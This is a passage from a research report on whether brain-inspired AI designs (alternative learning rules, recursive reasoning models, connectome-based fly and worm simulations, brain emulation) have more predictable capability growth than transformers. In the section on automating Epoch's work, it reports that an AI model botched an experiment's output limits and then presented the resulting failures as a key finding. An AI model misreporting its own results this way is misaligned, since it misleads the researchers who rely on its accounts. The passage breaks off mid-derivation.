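Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) were the first to fit scaling laws to an alternative to backpropagation, in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*. They trained some transformers with backpropagation and others with DFA, using models with 57 to 509 million weights and 30 billion tokens of English web text. The loss followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of −0.071 for backpropagation and −0.040 for DFA, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 15% with backpropagation but only 9% with DFA. In a control where only the top layer learned, the exponent was −0.019, which means the same increase in compute lowers the loss by about 4%. DFA was therefore training the lower layers, but not very well.

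DFA needs less arithmetic per token, but the difference is too small to make up for this. Even when Filipovich and colleagues counted its compute as only a third of backpropagation's, it was never the better choice. They had also helped DFA by using ordinary backpropagation inside each block of layers and random feedback only between blocks.

On this evidence, DFA scales regularly but worse. However, the model sizes tested span only a ninefold range, and nobody used the fitted curve to predict a larger run. The curve also has no floor, so extrapolating it far is risky.

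Results across different architectures look much less regular. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, trained two networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-32 is a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and ViT-Tiny is a small transformer for images. Their accuracies were:

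| Network | Backpropagation | DFA | Learned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 69.2% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 73.6% | 0.7% | 66.3% |

A forecaster who had seen only the ResNet results would have expected DFA to do poorly on ViT-Tiny, but not to fail almost completely. The training recipe probably contributed to the failure, because Filipovich and colleagues got DFA to work in much larger transformers after several adjustments to the feedback path.

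The last column shows Lin and colleagues' own method. They argue that a fixed random matrix fails because the right feedback depends on what the network is doing. They give each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the answer from that layer's activity, and they use the helper's gradients as feedback. This recovers most of the lost accuracy by imitating backpropagation more closely.

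DFA's accuracy can also vary more between runs than backpropagation's. Lin and colleagues applied DFA layer by layer to ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Over three runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, ten times that of backpropagation. On another network, AlexNet, DFA varied slightly less than backpropagation, so the rule alone doesn't explain the variation.

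One kind of irregularity is fairly easy to forecast. Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026), in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, trained a small network with DFA to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The network soon learned how common each digit was, then stayed near chance accuracy for several hundred steps before improving again. An identical network trained with backpropagation did not stall.

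The stall starts because each of the ten output units initially outputs "yes" about half the time, when the correct rate is one in ten. This produces nearly the same large error for every image. The random feedback sends this error to the hidden units and pushes them to extremes, where they barely respond to differences between images. Reddy and colleagues built a simplified model that used the network's starting state and no fitted constants. Across 48 settings, its predictions of how unevenly the units would lose sensitivity correlated at 0.91 with the results. An extension also gave approximate recovery times. Starting the output units at the correct average rate suppressed the collapse, so it is not inevitable in DFA.

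### Predictive coding and the depth barrier

The main obstacle for predictive coding has been depth. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) report in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that performance gets worse beyond about seven layers, because most of the error stays near the output and the early layers learn almost nothing.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found that the values take far longer to settle in wider and especially deeper networks, and that the signals passing forward can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. They fixed the forward signals by rescaling each layer according to the network's width and depth, and then trained networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST, reaching about 98% accuracy. Learning rates they had found on small networks also worked on much wider and deeper ones, which should reduce the irregularity caused by poor tuning. But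 MNIST is an easy test that needs far fewer than 128 layers.

*Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) also reached 128 layers on MNIST, by adding connections that carry the output error directly to selected layers, much as DFA does. On a harder test, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet images in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation.

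In their smaller experiments, Kerjan and colleagues compared fixing the output at or part of the way towards the right answer ("clamping") with gently pulling it in that direction ("nudging"). The two did about equally well on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, but nudging did much better on a shrunken version of ImageNet. A forecaster who had seen only the CIFAR-100 results might have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

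In some networks, predictive coding may scale regularly because it nearly matches backpropagation. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) proves for simplified linear networks that the weight changes of the two methods converge when the network is much wider than it is deep. In experiments on ordinary networks, the two methods agreed closely at large widths if the values had time to settle. A smooth scaling curve from such a network would therefore be weak evidence about the benefits of imitating the brain.

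No such curve exists yet for language. Salvatori and Forasassi trained a predictive coding transformer with 8.7 million weights, whose single block feeds back into itself, on 48 million tokens. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 110.8, against 112.6 for the same network trained with a more conventional gradient method, a difference of 0.016 nats. That is a good result for a method that had barely worked on transformers, but it comes from one model size. Researchers working on predictive coding have so far mostly been removing one obstacle after another, so error of recipe is likely to be large.

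### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient, describes a network that scored 41% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score was surprisingly high for such a small network, which had only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles.

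The design is based on the brain's use of different timescales. A slow module handles planning and a fast one handles details, and they take turns updating a shared internal state. An outer loop then feeds the result back in for another round, until the network triggers a stop.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, checked the result on hidden puzzles and reported its findings in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes:

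| Change to the method | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Increase the outer loop from one round to two | 13 points higher |
| Increase the outer loop from one round to eight | About twice as high |
| Train on only the 400 target puzzles, without 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
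| Use 300 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. With one round of the outer loop, the transformer did as well as the hierarchical model. With more rounds, the hierarchical model did somewhat better, but it also used more compute, which may explain part of its lead. The outer loop mattered mainly during training. Training with up to 16 rounds raised the score by more than 15 points, even when the finished model had only one round to answer.

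The model's score also measures a narrower ability than it seems to. The model receives an input grid and the puzzle's identification number, but not the worked examples. It learns what each number means during training, which includes the worked examples (but not the test answers) from the puzzles it will be tested on. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose number it didn't see in training.

A smaller successor further weakened the case for the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, drops the biological rationale and the two-module design, and applies one small network repeatedly to improve its answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights. Its score also depends on more than the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 attempts added 10.75 points,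 and that replacing the puzzle number with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero.

Salvatori and Forasassi applied the same repeated refinement to predictive coding. Their network had about 105,000 weights and solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in one attempt each. A version ten times larger, which used one long settling phase per puzzle instead of repeated refinement, solved 68.2%.

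These models are surprising partly because people compare them by size. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a small network that runs many times can do as much arithmetic as a larger one that runs once. The models' scores would stand out less if they were plotted against compute. The rest of the surprise comes from a new training recipe, and a new recipe could produce surprising results in transformers too.

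### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling is a language model from the company Pathway, and its developers make an explicit claim about predictability. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of neurons that interact only with their neighbours. Some connections are fixed after training, like a transformer's weights. Others change by Hebb's rule while the model reads, and serve as its working memory.

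Kosowski and colleagues report "Transformer-like scaling laws" for their brain-inspired model. Between 10 million and 1 billion weights, it rivalled GPT-2-type transformers of the same size, trained on the same data, on language and translation tasks. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this doesn't show that the model would keep up with a modern transformer. If the two designs do improve at the same rate, the result suggests that their growth is equally predictable, which gives the brain-inspired design no advantage.

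In their more ambitious argument for "foreseeable" AI, the developers want a family of models whose behaviour settles towards a limit as the number of neurons grows, much as the pressure of a gas becomes predictable when it contains enough molecules. A developer could then use small tests to predict how a much larger model would behave, or how a model would behave over a much longer task. This is a reasonable research goal, but the developers say the full theory has yet to be built. Testing it would require out-of-sample forecasts for larger models or longer tasks. *BDH-CQ* (2026) extends the work to ARC puzzles, which test ability rather than predictability.

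It is also unclear which part of the Dragon Hatchling produces its smooth scaling. Its Hebbian memory is closely related to linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention, so the same calculation can be described in biological or engineering terms. Researchers could investigate with an ablation study, replacing one brain-inspired feature at a time, such as the requirement that neurons' activity be sparse and positive, and fitting a new scaling law after each change.

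Crediting or blaming the brain-inspired part of a design for its capability growth requires an experiment of this kind. Besides meeting the usual conditions of a fair comparison, the experiment should keep the refinement loop and any voting the same. ARC Prize's ablations explain a high score at one size, but they can't show whether the hierarchy would make scores rise more smoothly as the model grew. Filipovich and colleagues came closer to what is needed by replacing the learning rule and measuring how the slope of the loss curve changed.

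### Becoming more capable without becoming more brain-like

If brain-like networks were generally more capable, forecasters could use a model's resemblance to the brain as an early sign of its abilities. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) offer a way to check this for vision. They trained more than 600 image-recognition models of different sizes on different amounts of data and compared them with recordings from the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

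For each brain area, they used a model's internal activity to predict how neurons had responded to the same images. They fitted the prediction on 90% of the images and tested it on the rest. A separate behavioural score compared the objects that the model and the primates tended to confuse. With $\tilde C$ for training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the scores followed

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06}.$$

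A perfect match would score 1. According to these formulas, going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase would raise them to 0.45 and 0.54. The neural score never exceeds 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps rising. The way models recognise and confuse objects can therefore become more like that of primates while their internal activity gets hardly any closer to the brain's.

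Some convolutional networks aligned well with brain activity before any training, when they could not yet recognise anything. Networks with more brain-like features, such as recurrent connections, aligned better when data were scarce, but the designs' alignment converged as the data increased.

Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they changed the learning rule. They trained small recurrent networks on a decision task and compared their activity with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. At high accuracy, the networks trained with learned feedback matched the recordings better than those trained with backpropagation. But on ImageNet, learned feedback was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation.

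## What simulations built from real brain wiring can and cannot show

Modellers build connectome-based models by copying the wiring of a real animal's brain instead of starting from a task. They then test what the copy can do. If wiring largely determined behaviour, they could predict a brain's abilities from a map of it.

### From a brain to a running model

The map comes from a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in a 2018 project, tracing one fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. In the later FlyWire project, which mapped about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, correction took 19 minutes per neuron.

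The finished map lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but modellers have to estimate each connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron) and strength. They estimate the sign with software that predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases. The simplest way to estimate the strength is to multiply the number of synapses by a constant.

The modeller also has to decide how a neuron behaves. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used leaky integrate-and-fire units, the same basic type as in many spiking language models. For neuron $i$, with voltage $v_i$ and incoming drive $g_i$,

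$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i.$$

When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from $j$ to $i$, upwards if $j$ is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 millivolts, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver spikes at once, or if about 50 each deliver a steady 100 spikes a second. The model uses the same constants for every neuron, although real neurons vary a great deal.

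Some models also include a body. The modeller must then decide how strongly an event in the simulated world activates each sensory neuron, and how far each output neuron moves a limb. A map of the brain does not contain these conversions, and the dispute over simulated flies is mainly about them.

### Worm models

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case to simulate because it has only about 300 neurons and the oldest wiring diagram, but progress has been slow. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched around 2011, produced basic crawling without any sensory feedback from the body to the neurons. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) also produced crawling by linking 279 neurons to muscles and letting forces on the body alter the neural activity.

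BAAIWorm, published in December 2024 by a team at Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, models the loop between brain, body and surroundings more fully. Its simulated worm uses 96 muscles to zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The model covers only 136 neurons but represents each in much more detail than the fly model does, dividing it into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest from their functional groups.

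They also compared how the neurons' activity rose and fell together in the model and in living worms, and found a close match. But they had adjusted the model's synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, so the match shows only that a network with this wiring can behave like the worm's, not that anyone could have predicted the activity from the map.

Direct measurements suggest that such a prediction would often be wrong. In another experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in living worms with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes not expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. The wiring also varies between worms, and two adults of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

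Other researchers have ignored the wiring and trained ordinary neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from recordings. With data from 284 worms, the networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, or up to roughly 20 seconds. In the type that scaled best, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If that trend continued, accurate predictions 180 steps ahead would require data from about 8,400 worms.

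This is a scaling law, and it includes a testable forecast. But it describes how well a network predicts a worm, whose own abilities stay the same however many recordings researchers collect.

### Testing a fly brain against real flies

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict behaviour. It contains 127,400 neurons. The researchers did not train the model, and they fitted only one constant, 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube (proboscis).

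They then randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. The comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the researchers had tuned the constant on it. A larger constant might have made MN9 fire in more of the shuffled networks, though probably by exciting neurons indiscriminately.

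In a larger test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. They compared the results with the model's predictions:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%), but most types have no effect, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of them (87%). The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because it identified 10 of the 14 types that moved the proboscis, with only one false positive.

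Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91% were consistent with experiment. Without the 106 from the proboscis test, the figure is 84%. The announcement of a later simulated fly, carried by Human Progress, gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the proboscis test alone.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though only partly when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both effects. It also predicted that one set of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would fail to activate a grooming neuron, despite making 78 synapses onto it. This was also correct, probably because the same touch neurons excite inhibitory neurons that hold the grooming neuron back, which a person reading the wiring diagram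 could easily miss.

The errors had recognisable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This is why the model failed to identify a neuron that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly wherever neuropeptides or constant background inhibition matter.

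So for two short reflexes, feeding and grooming, structure predicted present behaviour well, which supports static predictability.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom off dust, and then eats. The company called it a brain upload. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly. The team connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints, and to an existing model of the fly's visual system. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and motor signals to the simulated body.

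The brain model controls the legs indirectly. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses a handful of them to control turning, speed and grooming, and its team chose by hand how strongly each one acts. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. It also calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

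The wiring helps explain the simulated fly's decision to groom when dust touches its antennae, but not its realistic walk. The model of Shiu and colleagues had already reproduced that decision without a body. Philip Shiu now leads engineering at Eon and is an author of the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

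Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk proves little. *The digital sphinx* describes a simulated fly body controlled through the wiring of a worm. Signals from the fly's body pass through a trainable network into a model of the worm's 302 neurons, whose settings never change. A second trainable network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team used reinforcement learning to train both networks to imitate a walking fly, and the hybrid learned to walk.

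A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a plan for six-legged walking. Brunton's team argues that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning happens outside the worm's network. They did not test this, and reviewers asked for that control in comments eLife published with the paper. One reviewer also thought the result might be meaningful. Worms crawl rhythmically, and the trained networks may have used that rhythm to time the fly's steps. Behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, might be much harder to get from a worm's wiring.

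The same reviewer asked how anyone could tell a good model from a bad one if the mistake were less obvious than putting a worm's brain in a fly. One way is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the wiring was not responsible for it. Another is to check the model's predictions about individual neurons, since there is no reason to expect a network trained to imitate walking to get those right.

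The visual model that Eon borrowed does well on both tests, even though its makers trained it. They fixed which neurons connect and fitted 734 other values so that the network could detect motion in films. Many of its simulated neurons responded to light, dark and direction much as the real ones do, and the results depended strongly on the correct wiring and connection signs. So wiring can still matter in a trained model, but a video of a plausible walk isn't enough to tell whether it does.

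More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after researchers at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map covers about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" because modellers could use it to connect the brain to the body instead of relying on invented controls.

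People soon posted videos of the fly's wiring playing computer games and steering a robot. Most of the projects whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation through the wiring to movement. One demonstration played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or retrained the connections themselves, which makes the original wiring largely irrelevant.

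### Responding and learning

All these models describe how neurons respond to one another over milliseconds or seconds, known as forward dynamics. A brain also has update rules, which determine how its connections change with experience. If $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons, $u_t$ the input from the senses and $W_t$ the strengths of the connections, then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t; W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + h(x_t, W_t, m_t),$$

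where $m_t$ stands for chemical signals such as dopamine. The function $f$ is the forward dynamics and $h$ is the update rule. Most connectome models set $h$ to zero. Their connections have the same strengths after a simulated year as at the start, so the fly responds to its thousandth drop of sugar just as it did to its first.

Researchers know much less about $h$ than about $f$. Some connections strengthen or weaken within a second, others over minutes or hours, and over days a brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Each process depends on different chemistry. Electron microscopy can't track these changes, because mapping destroys the brain and so records only a single moment. Biologists can measure how a synapse changes in a dish, but a rule that fits those experiments may not hold in a living animal.

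Transformers also keep their weights fixed while they answer questions, but their developers have the rule for updating those weights and can run it again on a larger network with more data. All transformer scaling curves come from doing this. A connectome model is more like a copy of trained weights without the program that trained them, so it has no loss curve to extrapolate and no point in training at which an ability could suddenly appear. Its results therefore can't support or undermine the idea that the capabilities of brain-inspired systems grow more smoothly than those of transformers.

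Comparing models of different animals would not show how capability grows. BAAIWorm has 136 detailed neurons, while the model of Shiu and colleagues has 127,400 identical ones, so a trend line drawn between them would mostly reflect the modellers' choices.

Connectome models have one advantage for forecasters, because their end point is known. As a copy of a fly's brain gets more accurate, its abilities should approach those of a fly and then stop improving. Transformer developers have no comparable target. The known end point helps only while developers are trying to match the animal, and can't be used to predict what a fly brain with twice as many neurons could do.

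Even a model that qualified as an emulation might be unable to learn, because learning is not among the requirements for a minimal brain emulation in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) of their findings. The requirements are nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, varied cell types, and neurons that run at the speed of real spikes and are at least as detailed as those of Shiu and colleagues.

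Fly researchers could start by testing whether they can predict how a simulated fly learns something that real flies learn. Male flies, for example, learn to court less after a female rejects them. Modellers could add an update rule to the connectome, register a prediction of how quickly the simulated fly will learn this, and compare its learning with that of real flies. They could then add neurons and repeat the test. Until someone runs a test like this, connectome models provide almost no evidence about how predictably capabilities grow.

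### From fly to mouse to human

The figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for each species show how far the data fall short for larger brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly (brain) | About 140,000 | All | Not yet possible neuron by neuron across the brain |
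| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients |

Even the mapped fragments are unfinished. In the cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex, people have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much.

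Running the models is less of an obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take one or two terabytes of memory, a few times what the largest single graphics processor had in 2025. A human brain would take one to three petabytes, about a thousand times more. For brains of this size, memory and the speed of connections between processors limit a simulation more than the speed of arithmetic does.

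Wiring maps and recordings of neural activity will probably not improve at the same pace. Researchers can image a dead brain for years, so mapping a whole mouse brain is mainly a matter of cost and engineering. Recording every neuron in a living mouse may remain impossible for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in deep tissue and probes reach only a few thousand cells. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to mammals.

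Some support for this comes from fish. Researchers built a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of one zebrafish larva, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But that circuit holds the eyes steady, a basic function that probably varies little between individuals.

Applying the rules to mammals would be a much larger extrapolation. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of their behavior, whereas learning shapes much of the function of the mammalian cortex. A good enough scan might still capture what a mouse had learned before it died, if the images showed how strong each synapse was. But without an update rule, the model would start with the mouse's memories and never add to them. This matters little for a fly's feeding reflex, but it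 would matter a great deal for a human emulation, because a person who couldn't form new memories would be unable to do most jobs.

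## Whether human minds are a guide to what a brain-like system will do

Human experience is most useful for forecasting when the system is a faithful emulation of a known person. Suppose a company had a working emulation of an accountant. Its developers could predict whether it could audit a small firm by checking whether the accountant had ever done so, without needing a scaling law. They could also give the accountant and the copy the same tests. If the copy's answers differed from the accountant's by no more than the accountant's own answers vary from week to week, the developers could treat the accountant's work record as a description of what the copy can do.

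Most of the forecasting power would come from that record, not from psychology as a science. Psychologists predict strangers' performance only moderately well. In a 2022 review of hiring methods, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, the highest of the methods they compared, while tests of cognitive ability have a correlation of 0.31. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance between workers. A person's own past can be a better guide, even over decades. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2000 that 101 Scots took the same intelligence test at ages 11 and 77, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63.

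Human abilities also tend to occur together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and nearly every adult who can do skilled work can also follow instructions and notice when a document is blank. An employer who has seen a little of someone's work can therefore guess a lot about their other abilities. A faithful emulation should have the same combination of abilities, so the same guesses should work for it.

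### The uneven profile of current models

Those guesses often fail for transformers. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath. These are research-level mathematics problems that can occupy specialists for days or weeks. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) describes its 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including video animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, according to figures published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and discussed in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

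Results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from tests of office work at Epoch AI fill in the middle of the range:

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on an ordinary computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch's work tasks | Share of an employee's quality criteria met | 65% |
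| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects a client would accept | 20.8% |

The percentages measure different things, so the gaps between rows have no exact meaning. The contrast between mathematics and freelance work is less strange than it looks, because few human mathematicians could animate a video or draw up plans for a house. Scores on the index also depend on the software around the model. In July 2026, some of the improvement came from adding a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

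Tasks within one profession make a fairer comparison. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the kind of work that Epoch's staff do. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher capable of Tier 4 mathematics might also set the limit too low, but would probably catch the mistake before writing up the results. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met its standard for employees.

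New models also improve unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, observes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 barely improved on Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and did worse on a few. On the Remote Labor Index, however, it scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the model as often expert but still well behind people in some areas, and adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

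People nonetheless still predict these systems' behaviour as they would predict a person's. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2024) reports a study in which people saw a question that someone had answered rightly or wrongly, then said how this changed their expectations for another question. The study collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but language models' successes and failures did not follow the pattern they expected. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to trust it with, because its early successes had made them overconfident.

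A brain-inspired architecture would not necessarily fix this. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement. The uneven profile therefore probably depends a lot on how developers train the models. A spiking language model trained on the same text and rewards would probably have a similar profile, and its resemblance to a brain might make people more confident in their guesses about it without making those guesses more accurate.

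### Brain size and ability

An emulation would start with a human profile of abilities, but its developers might want to make it more capable. Whether human experience would still help predict its behavior depends on what is known about larger brains. The evidence comes from comparisons between species and between people.

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, is a scaled-up primate brain and not a special design. She counts neurons by dissolving preserved brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 11 times as heavy, compared with about 35 times among rodents, whose neurons get larger as well. The human cerebral cortex, which scientists long thought was overdeveloped, has about 19%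 of the brain's neurons, roughly the same share as in other mammals, according to MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*.

Neuron counts do not give a forecaster a simple rule, though. BuzzFeed News' *does brain size matter* explains that African elephants have three times as many neurons as people but only a third as many in the cortex, so the two counts rank the species differently. Scientists prefer the cortical count partly because they already know that people are more capable. A forecaster would have to choose a count without knowing which system will be more capable.

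If Herculano-Houzel is right, the primate record even counts against smooth growth in ability. By the same scaling rule, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, so the human brain has a similar plan but about three times as many neurons. Language and cumulative technology appeared somewhere in that range. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argues from the comparison with other apes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences. Much of the difference may instead come from culture, since each generation of humans learns what earlier ones discovered. In that case, the number of neurons would not be the main cause.

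Within our own species, size matters much less. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in a preregistered study of 13,608 people in Britain. Intelligence tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3 or 4 points higher on average:

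$$0.19 \times 15 \approx 2.9, \qquad 0.24 \times 15 = 3.6.$$

Brain volume explains only about 5% of the variation in intelligence test scores. Extending the trend to an emulation with twice as many neurons would be a mistake. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10%, so a doubled brain would be about ten standard deviations above average, where there are no people to measure. The correlation may also exist partly because factors such as childhood nutrition affect both brain size and intelligence.

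The larger problem is that none of these studies involved adding anything to an adult brain. A person with a large brain grew it in the womb and in childhood, and the extra neurons formed their connections while that person was learning to see and speak. To add neurons to an adult emulation, the developer would have to decide where they connect and how strongly, in a network whose existing connections already hold the person's skills and memories.

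A simple model shows how badly this could go. Suppose each neuron's activity $r$ is the sum of an outside input $I$ and a contribution $w r$ from each of $N$ neighbours. When the activity settles,

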